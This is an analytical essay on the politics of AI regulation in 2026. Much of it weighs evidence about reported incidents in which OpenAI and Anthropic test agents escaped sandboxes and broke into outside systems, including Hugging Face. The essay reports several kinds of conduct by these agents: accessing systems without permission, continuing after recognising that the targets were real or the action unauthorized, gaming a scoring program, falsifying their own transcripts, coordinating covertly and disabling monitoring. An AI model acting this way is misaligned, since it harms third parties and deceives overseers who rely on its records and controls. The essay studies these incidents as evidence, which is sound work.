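If lawmakers mainly follow their own party's supporters, their attention to AI depends on whether it becomes a party issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *Policy & Internet*, 2026) examines how this began in state legislatures. The study surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

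At that time, 65% of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it, as 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government rules. These figures are tentative because only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it.

The researchers identified four things that can trigger a party split: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI focused on racial discrimination. Civil rights and consumer groups supported it, insurance associations opposed it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill to restrict facial recognition in policing and schools won more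 Republican votes. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and only two witnesses opposed it.

Campaigners can exploit this by presenting AI as part of whichever policy area suits them, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". In their Idaho case, the prior agenda is clear. In 2019 the state considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Such software threatens companies that sell bail insurance, because they lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The head of their trade association was central to drafting the bill. Its supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, supporters argued for transparency instead. The amended bill passed unanimously.

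A representative of Idaho's defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", almost exactly the garbage can model's description of such proposals. The case also shows that an industry may seek AI regulation because AI threatens its business.

Because the study covered only laws that passed, it can't show how often party conflict stopped a bill from passing. Its cases also predate the current dispute. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes AI as a rare subject of agreement between the parties in 2023, but reports that members' views were strikingly partisan in 2026. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who had voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election supported a pause, compared with 44% of those who had voted Republican, according to Blaze Media. But 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity,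 so the parties' voters seem to disagree more about whether to pause AI than about how dangerous it is.

Counting how often lawmakers mention competition with China would also miss disagreement among them. The competition frame's share of congressional AI messages rose from around zero to about 25% between 2017 and 2019, according to Schiff. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found that by April 2026, members of both parties were invoking a race with China to justify very different policies.

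Some agreement remained after the summer's events. thezvi quotes a commentator who watched a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents after the attack and found it "extremely bipartisan". They said every senator there supported new legislation and much stricter liability for developers. But senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more worried about it than other senators.

### Data for a study of the years since 2023

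A study of who has led lawmakers' attention since 2023 would have to measure advocates' activity directly, which neither Schiff nor Barberá and colleagues did. It would need at least the following data series, dated to the day.

| What to measure | Possible data |
|---|---|
| Lawmakers' attention | Hearings, speeches, bills, press releases and posts by each member |
| Advocates' activity | Reports, advertisements and public statements, counted separately for safety groups, AI companies, critics of present harms and opponents of regulation |
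| Press and public attention | News coverage, searches, and polls that repeat the same questions |
| Events | Incidents, with separate dates for occurrence and disclosure; model releases; resignations |
| Spending | Advertising and campaign money, by date and by target |
| Private contact | Meetings, briefings and the placement of funded staff |

Existing spending totals are often too broad to show who leads lawmakers' attention. Michigan Public reports that AI-focused political committees had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026. To test whether that money changed what lawmakers talked about, a researcher would need to know when the committees spent it and in which races.

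The researcher would also have to classify messages by frame, separating loss of control, misuse and present harms. Otherwise a senator's response to parents' worries about chatbots would count as a success for groups that warn of extinction. The list of events should come from people who haven't seen the attention data, because someone who has may include only the incidents that made headlines.

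Even with all of this, a few weeks in September 2026 could dominate the results. If most of the rise in attention happened in two or three of the roughly 195 weeks from the start of 2023 to the end of that month, a regression over the whole period would mainly describe those weeks. Comparing individual lawmakers would be more informative. A researcher could check whether members who met safety advocates before the attack reacted to it sooner than similar members who had not. But advocates choose to meet lawmakers who seem likely to listen, so those members might have reacted sooner anyway. A fairer comparison would use meetings that took place or fell through for unrelated reasons, such as a last-minute change to the voting schedule.

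## Checking whether the danger is real apart from its advocates

Counting messages can show who drew lawmakers' attention to AI, but not whether the danger was real. To settle that, an investigator has to ask what people would still know about AI systems if the safety movement had said nothing. Four kinds of evidence can help, though each has a weakness.

An admission against interest, such as a company's report that its own product broke into someone else's computers, loses its value as evidence if making it helps the speaker more than it hurts. Confirmation by organizations with different funders protects against a bias that one set of donors or companies might share, but only if each organization has its own evidence. Measurements that others can repeat don't depend on anyone's honesty, but outsiders need access to the system to repeat them. Harm to a third party is more useful as evidence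 when the victim is named, because the victim has its own records and can publicly contradict the official account.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose this incident. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its infrastructure, reached a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Its staff had worked from a log of more than 17,000 events, and they reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They did not yet know whose agents these were or which model powered them, so they can't have shaped the account to incriminate OpenAI.

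Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its. It had been testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and looked for material that would help them pass the test. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's later technical reconstruction told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, that reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions and showed that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets.

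Two fuller accounts followed on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

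Nobody involved disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, but accounts of the purpose differ. OpenAI and Hugging Face's investigators both say the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the agents' records as evidence, because an agent trying to fool a scorer may also falsify its own transcript. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked.

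Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July started an investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. These versions may be partly compatible, since OpenAI could have noticed odd activity on its own network and then learned from Hugging Face what it meant. In all of them, Hugging Face had announced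 the attack before OpenAI realised whose agents were behind it.

The remaining dispute is about blame. OpenAI attributes the attack largely to misalignment and calls it a "warning shot" for the world. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls it "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. In his view, a company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not secured. OpenAI and Bonta agree on what happened, and both explanations could be correct.

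### Was OpenAI's admission really against its interest?

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that a frightening admission advertises the product, which is somewhat persuasive here. OpenAI described the attack as "unprecedented" and as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which a customer might read as praise. Statements of that kind deserve less weight.

Other parts of the account did not help OpenAI. The company acknowledged that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that failure. Fifteen state attorneys general had by then ordered the company to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).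 California is now asking a court for civil penalties and any profits from the practices it calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public when the state sued, and notes that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, it counts somewhat against the theory that companies talk up danger to sell their products, because OpenAI had not publicized most of the cases.

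California has mixed motives. A prosecutor who wants penalties has reason to make the defendant look reckless. But the state also depends on the AI industry, which gave officials an obvious reason not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that venture capital for AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

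### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company.

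Anthropic's admission is in one respect stronger than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI came forward, whereas neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. It also used the disclosure to compare itself favourably with OpenAI, stressing that it had found the cases through its own review and that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. Those remarks deserve less weight than the disclosure itself.

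Outside confirmation is weaker. Anthropic did not name the three organisations, so reporters can't question them. It carried out the review with Irregular, which supplied the test environments and is therefore too closely involved to count as a neutral check. The registry that carried the malicious package removed it automatically, so the registry should have its own record. METR is conducting a separate investigation, but at Anthropic's request.

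That investigation proved useful before METR had published any findings. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic, while gathering material for METR in August, found a batch of transcripts that its first review had missed. They included a fourth case, from January 2026, in which a model took over an administrator's account at another organisation and read one person's private information. A company may therefore undercount such incidents even when it searches its own records in good faith.

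People still disagree about what caused the incidents, and Anthropic has changed its own position. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By the end of August, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it no longer believed they were "operational issues alone". Representative Greg Casar was dissatisfied with the company's answers to his questions and wrote back that it had not said whether it would guarantee against a recurrence.

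Later reports involve organizations that could confirm or deny them without relying on an AI company. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. The article comes from a trade site and needs checking, but a reporter could ask the police, who would have received the tip. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian national health database, and California's complaint mentions foreign government databases with health information. Both accounts are second-hand. A statement by the Australian government, which answers to neither American philanthropists nor AI companies, would be much better evidence.

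The claim that every leading company has had such failures has less support. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the problem, but OpenAI benefits from spreading the blame. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, so for now the claim depends mainly on METR.

### Setting aside METR and Redwood Research

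METR and Redwood Research both have ties to effective altruism, so someone who distrusts them might expect them to exaggerate the danger in their report. But they also depended on OpenAI, which would give them a reason to understate it.

METR's investigators disclosed the limits on their independence and access. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove any information that was not already public. Fortune (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. METR dates its start to 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions.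 It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

So it's worth seeing what remains without the two organisations, and then without OpenAI too.

| Claim about the breach | Without METR and Redwood | Without OpenAI as well |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Stands | Stands, on Hugging Face's own logs |
| The agents were OpenAI's | Stands, on OpenAI's admission | Lost, since Hugging Face did not know whose they were on 16 July |
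| The agents coordinated through a message board | Stands, on OpenAI's account | Partly lost, since Hugging Face recorded a swarm but did not report a message board |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Much weaker, since METR counted them | Lost |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring | Lost | Lost |

The central fact is therefore still supported when we exclude every source connected to effective altruism. We lose mostly detail about how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. OpenAI's admission is the only item in the table that can establish who was responsible, and it's hard to see why a company would falsely confess to a crime against another company. Willison's detail about the credentials also suggests that the two companies' records matched.

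Hugging Face is a particularly good witness because it draws a different lesson from the attack than most safety advocates do. It makes its money from open models, which anyone can download and run. When the safeguards on commercial models blocked its staff's attempts to analyse the attack, they used an open model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that safety would come from openness and broad access to AI. The company may have wanted its attacker to seem formidable, as victims of break-ins often do, but it had no reason to help anyone who wants tighter control over who can use AI.

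The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI cites its finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved in July, are increasingly able to carry out long and complex cyber operations. This finding measures ability and does not confirm the breach. A critic might set the institute aside too, given Politico's claim that researchers with ties to effective altruism dominated Britain's work on advanced AI, but doing so would not change anything in the table.

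Other apparent confirmations add little. The 15 attorneys general relied on what they called "facts already in the public record". California largely did the same, and it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with material the company had already published. In November, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf spoke of up to 700 agents, according to the Finnish outlet ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, but he probably got the number from METR.

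The evidence is weakest on repeatability. OpenAI has shut down the model mainly responsible and locked it away, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test, and OpenAI holds most of the transcripts. The closest thing to a repetition is the review by Anthropic, a rival company that looked for the same sort of failure in its own models and found it.

### Have agents acted outside their limits?

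People who argue about these incidents often fail to separate three claims: that AI agents have already acted outside the limits their developers set, that such failures will grow more severe, and, most seriously, that AI may cause human extinction. Good evidence for one claim may have very little bearing on the others.

The evidence above makes it close to certain that agents have reached systems they had no permission to enter. The cases differ on whether the agents disregarded a limit. In OpenAI's records, an agent reasoned that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack then went ahead. Anthropic, by contrast, placed no restriction in its instructions on where its models could look, and wrongly told them that they were offline. In the January case, the model treated the targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its recorded reasoning and raised the possibility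 that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. A person in that position might have made the same mistake. The conduct of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse, because it recognised in its reasoning in all four relevant runs that the system was real, and did not stop for that reason in any of them.

### Will the failures grow more severe?

OpenAI predicts that such incidents will become more common and that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be as capable. Its own training records also show that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents became more frequent during one training run for the model behind most of the July attack. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Bonta also cites a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

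Anthropic is more hopeful. Of the three models in its July disclosure, the oldest carried on after recognising a real target, the next reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. The company took "cautious optimism" from its findings but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison. The case it found later weakens the pattern somewhat, because an even older model repeatedly tried to abandon its task, and Anthropic worries less about that model's conduct than about that of the newer Mythos 5.

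Demonstrating an improvement would take a lot of testing. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. To be 95% confident that a new model's rate was below that, a tester would need roughly 70,000 runs without an incident (three times 23,500, by a standard rule of thumb). That assumes the runs are independent, but four of the six affected runs came from the same scenario, so the tester would also want a variety of scenarios.

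After Anthropic's announcement, lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, a firm that advises companies on such matters, commented that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More have followed, but a rising number of disclosures is poor evidence that failures are increasing, because companies started looking for them after July. Anthropic's January case also became public months after its April ones, so a chart by date of disclosure would show a surge that might not appear in a chart by date of occurrence.

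Part of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. How bad a failure is depends on what a system can do, how readily it oversteps, and how well its developer contains it. The UK institute's results concern ability, which is rising. Anthropic's optimism is mostly about how readily systems overstep. Bonta's complaint is about containment, which a company could improve without changing the model. One later episode suggests that containment is improving only slowly. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. According to California, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

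On balance, more severe incidents seem likely if companies keep testing stronger systems under weak controls. The evidence doesn't show that they are inevitable.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

Nobody can observe this in advance, so the evidence has to be indirect. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for extinction risk, and one can ask what evidence the incidents provide for each step.

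| Step in the argument | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| It is hard to specify what people want a system to do | Supports the step: agents pursued a passing score in ways nobody intended |
| A system acquires resources because they help with almost any goal | Some support: OpenAI found agents gathering access and credentials for the swarm's general use |
| It resists correction or shutdown | Mixed: the Associated Press reports Bonta's statement that OpenAI found agents able to disable monitoring, but one of Anthropic's models kept trying to quit |
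| People cannot regain control | No support so far: OpenAI stopped the runs and deactivated the model |

Experts who accept all of this still reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and Hinton left Google to warn of the risks. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", though such a loss need not mean extinction. Oddly, the complaint also mocks fantasies of rogue AI. On the other side, Luccioni and LaCroix consider the alarm about extinction a moral panic.

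They disagree mainly about the last step. In July, people ended the attack by switching things off, as Turing had suggested in 1951. Pessimists expect that to stop working once a system is much more capable than the people supervising it. They point out that the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure before anyone intervened. Sceptics see no reason to assume that such a system will exist, or that its developers will have learned nothing in the meantime.

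The July breach is much better evidence about OpenAI's security in the summer of 2026 than about whether humanity will go extinct. Suppose someone gave extinction a 5% chance beforehand and thinks such a breach is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, and it should raise their estimate to about 9.5%. Someone who accepts Bonta's explanation would expect careless testing to produce a breach in either world, so their estimate should stay close to 5%.

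### The difficulty of applying the test of disproportion

Sociologists test for a moral panic by asking whether the reaction is out of proportion to the harm. By that test, the reaction to the July attack looks enormous beside the damage so far. The agents opened five customer datasets and took some credentials, and Wolf said in November that they had stolen nothing critical. Anthropic's cases add a few hundred rows of data, 15 systems that ran a bad package and one person's private details. If human criminals had done all this, probably only the security press would have covered it.

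But people reacted to what the attack suggested about the future, and there is no agreed estimate of future harm to compare their reaction with. In a world of about eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Someone who starts with the higher estimate will find the public reaction feeble, and someone who starts with the lower one may find it hysterical, but both judgments just restate those starting estimates.

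Goode's clues are easier to use, because an investigator can check whether people have inflated particular facts, and some have. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. ITPro says, without giving a source, that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating "tens of thousands" of breaches. These exaggerations came from a law-enforcement office and a trade publication, not from safety groups. Companies have also erred by being too reassuring. In late July OpenAI wrote of "a small number of cases" in which its models had misused other people's accounts. That is a narrower category than a loss of control, but few readers would have guessed that the company would later admit to more than 80 losses of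 control.

The test also works better on one remedy at a time than on the alarm as a whole. OpenAI said that its stricter controls after the attack slowed its research. What happened to Hugging Face is enough to justify that slowdown, and to justify a rule that makes companies report such incidents, whatever one thinks about extinction. Halting the training of more capable models would be a far greater sacrifice, so its supporters need good evidence that the failures will grow more severe. The case for banning superintelligence depends on something close to the extinction claim. Showing that extinction is unproven therefore weakens the case for the ban but not the case for reporting.

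## Weighing the evidence: the campaign for an AI slowdown, July to September 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026. By 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, lawmakers had introduced two bills, employees of rival AI companies had signed an open letter, METR had published its investigation and Jacob Coxon had resigned. The Stanford Review attributes this run of events to effective altruists who planned ahead. The break-in was real, so the charge depends on what people had prepared, when they prepared it, and whether they believed what they said.

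### How to test an explanation of one case

Process tracing tests an explanation of a single case by looking for the evidence it predicts. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified such evidence by whether it must exist if the explanation is true, and whether anything else could have produced it.

A "hoop test" is a check for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If a congressman drafted a bill because of a break-in, for example, he must have known about the break-in before he drafted it. If he didn't, the explanation is wrong, but even if he did, he may have drafted the bill for some other reason.

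A "smoking gun" is evidence that only one explanation would produce, such as a message in which an advocate tells colleagues to exaggerate a danger that the advocate privately doubts. Such a message would nearly settle the matter, but not finding one would mean little, because most people who deceive the public don't leave messages like that where reporters can read them.

Few real traces are so clear-cut, so Andrew Bennett, and later Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, expressed the tests as probabilities. An investigator starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the two explanations start out equally likely.

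| Result of the test | Probability if the explanation is true | Probability if its rival is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test passed | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Hoop test failed | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Smoking gun found | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| Smoking gun not found | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 45% |

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
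|---|---|
| 4 June | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues an export-control order that takes two Anthropic models offline |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents carry out the main attack on Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
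| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |
| 23 July | Lawmakers introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | About 1,300 employees of AI companies sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 24 September | Pirate Wires reports that a communications firm worked with Coxon |

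### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.

The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)" printed at the foot of every page. The official House record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* gives these dates correctly in the article, but its headline describes the draft as the introduction.

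The stamp shows only that this version existed by that date. Drafting must have begun earlier, perhaps much earlier. Each page also has a reference number ending in 13, and if that is a version number, twelve versions came before this one.

On 13 July, Hugging Face had not yet announced the attack, and OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were behind it. The intrusion cannot have prompted the bill unless someone at Hugging Face told the drafters about it. The Stanford Review's statement that Lieu was the first congressman to draft legislation "in direct response" to the incident therefore fails a hoop test.

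Others besides the Stanford Review saw the bill as a response. A press report that Lieu reposted, Office of Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), says the two congressmen introduced it "in light of" OpenAI's admission. That may be true of the bill's introduction, which came two days after the admission. Lieu's staff also encouraged this reading in a press release, Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which presents the bill as an answer to "two recent incidents", one of them the attack on Hugging Face.

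The draft bill doesn't fit the attack very well. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended once the agents got out, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But anyone who drafted the bill because of this attack would surely have written it to clearly cover the attack.

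The sponsors do not seem to have changed the draft much before introducing the bill. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which describes the text on the day of introduction, gives the same main thresholds. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing power.

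The endorsements in the press release may also predate the news. None of the five supporters quoted mentions Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praises the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question", which would be odd wording if he wrote it just after OpenAI had announced what it called an unprecedented incident.

The reaction account could still be right if the bill was a response to an earlier event. In an article promoting the bill, Lieu cited the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which came after the government concluded that the safeguards on Anthropic's models were inadequate. He complained that officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them "no graduated options". The draft sets out graduated measures, from slowing a model down to shutting it off, and requires Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Department before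 ordering any of them. These provisions fit the June order much better than the July attack.

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. This requirement may have a different source, since Politico reports that Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June. Comparing the two texts would show whether Moran reused his earlier wording.

### The FRONTIER Act

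The FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents. It would also replace differing state rules on catastrophic risk with a national standard.

*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026), says the sponsors developed the act as part of the same framework as the draft. Representative Scott Peters said he had supported the initial draft so that Congress could develop a better bill.

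Only one of the six sponsors quoted in that announcement, Erin Houchin, mentioned the attack. She said an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" and that such incidents should not stay hidden. Kingdon would expect a lawmaker with a ready proposal to use a focusing event this way.

The FRONTIER Act also does not fit well with a plan by a united movement. Leicht reported that prominent safety groups had opposed the Great American AI Act. These groups may have preferred the FRONTIER Act, which came later, but they had not spent the early summer working towards it.

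### What the draft date does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of finding a draft older than the disclosure is 0.8 if the preparation account is true and 0.2 if the reaction account is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Someone who thought the two accounts equally likely before seeing such a draft should then favour preparation by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

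The probability is set at 0.2 because the drafters may have been reacting to something earlier, such as the June order. If the reaction account refers only to the attack on Hugging Face, the probability is close to zero and the ratio is far higher.

An early draft is likely under both the preparation and invention hypotheses. If its probability is 0.8 under each, the likelihood ratio is 1, so finding the draft doesn't change the odds between them.

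| Account | Probability before | Probability of an older draft | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Invention | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Reaction | 33% | 0.2 | 11% |

The early draft raises the probability of the invention account from 33% to 44%, so a critic could truthfully say that it makes that account more likely. But it raises the probability of the preparation account just as much, and the reaction account's probability falls by the total of the two increases.

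The company-strategy account needs another kind of evidence. A company that wanted to shut out small rivals would gain little from the Kill Switch Act, which applies only to businesses with large AI revenues. Violating an emergency order could cost such a business up to $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act is harder to judge because it also focuses on the largest developers but would give the industry the national standard it has long requested.

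### The Stanford Review's case

The Stanford Review argues that a network of people with shared donors and friendships was ready to exploit whatever happened, and that it did so at every stage. It doesn't claim that anyone staged the attack.

When the attack became public, advocacy groups already had a bill they could support. A week after OpenAI's announcement, about 1,300 employees of competing companies had signed a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, gave organisational support. The Stanford Review links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruist organisations and political donations, and Encode AI to donors close to the movement. METR and Redwood Research, which have similar ties, then published a 91-page report that gave the campaign technical support.

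On 8 September the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet people at three advocacy organisations reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Twenty-seven members of Congress also reposted it. Four days later, while lawmakers and the press were paying close attention, Amodei published his essay. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

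Townhall (2026), a conservative site, adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the effective altruist donor Dustin Moskovitz. It also reports that the fourteenth person to repost the thread worked for Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz funds.

Several of The Stanford Review's claims can be compared with other records.

| Claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
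| OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 21 July | Wrong for Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July |
| Lieu drafted his bill in direct response | Wrong: the draft is from 13 July or earlier |
| Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July | The date is right, and the framework was public by 4 June |
| Lieu and Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic | Needs explaining: companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings usually combine gifts from employees and company political committees |
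| More than 1,200 agents colluded to escape | Loose: METR found that roughly 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack |
| Three accounts reposted Coxon's thread within 15 minutes | Townhall reports the same and names all three people |
| The attack was a "standalone" incident | Wrong: Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models on 30 July, and later a fourth |

Correcting the date of Lieu's draft helps The Stanford Review's case in one respect. It shows that Lieu already had the bill before the attack and did not write it in reaction. That is at least consistent with premeditation, though it is not evidence of bad faith.

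The correction about the "standalone" incident does more to weaken the argument that effective altruists exaggerated, because Anthropic's cases show that the incident was not the only one. They would have been exaggerating if they had presented a single odd accident as a trend.

The personal ties are mostly credible, but they add little to the case for a prior agenda. People in such a small field will often have a donor, employer or friend in common, as the shared-links calculation showed. The organisers had help, but the ties can't explain why 1,300 employees of rival companies each decided to sign a letter that could annoy their employers.

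Amodei's essay has several possible explanations. Dossier reads it as an attempt to form a cartel whose compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors, and reports that Vice President JD Vance suggested the companies' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse". The Stanford Review presents the essay as the culmination of the effective altruists' effort. Amodei may simply have been responding to a public resignation from his own company. The publication date isn't enough to choose between these explanations without the dates of his drafts.

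### A post about preparing for a crisis

Critics could cite gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post apparently from June 2026, as apparent proof of a prior agenda. It argues that advocates concerned about AI could better influence laws after a crisis if they prepared in advance, and it recommends building relationships with congressional staff and circulating short proposals early. The post cites a report from March 2026 and doesn't mention Hugging Face, which fits a June date.

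The argument rests on three precedents. A three-page proposal that the US Treasury had drafted months before the 2008 financial collapse set the terms of the bank rescue. A law on reporting cyber incidents drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The surveillance powers that Congress granted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 came from older proposals. In all three cases, gabsherm notes, the laws came from relationships inside government.

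The post is clear evidence for preparation, but it isn't a smoking gun for invention, since gabsherm describes the danger as real.

People may also quote the post's statement that "very little work exists" too broadly. It refers only to work on how researchers and advocates should communicate when a crisis comes. The post says other groups had already produced draft laws and congressional testimony, and adds, "The proposals exist. The positioning is what is missing."

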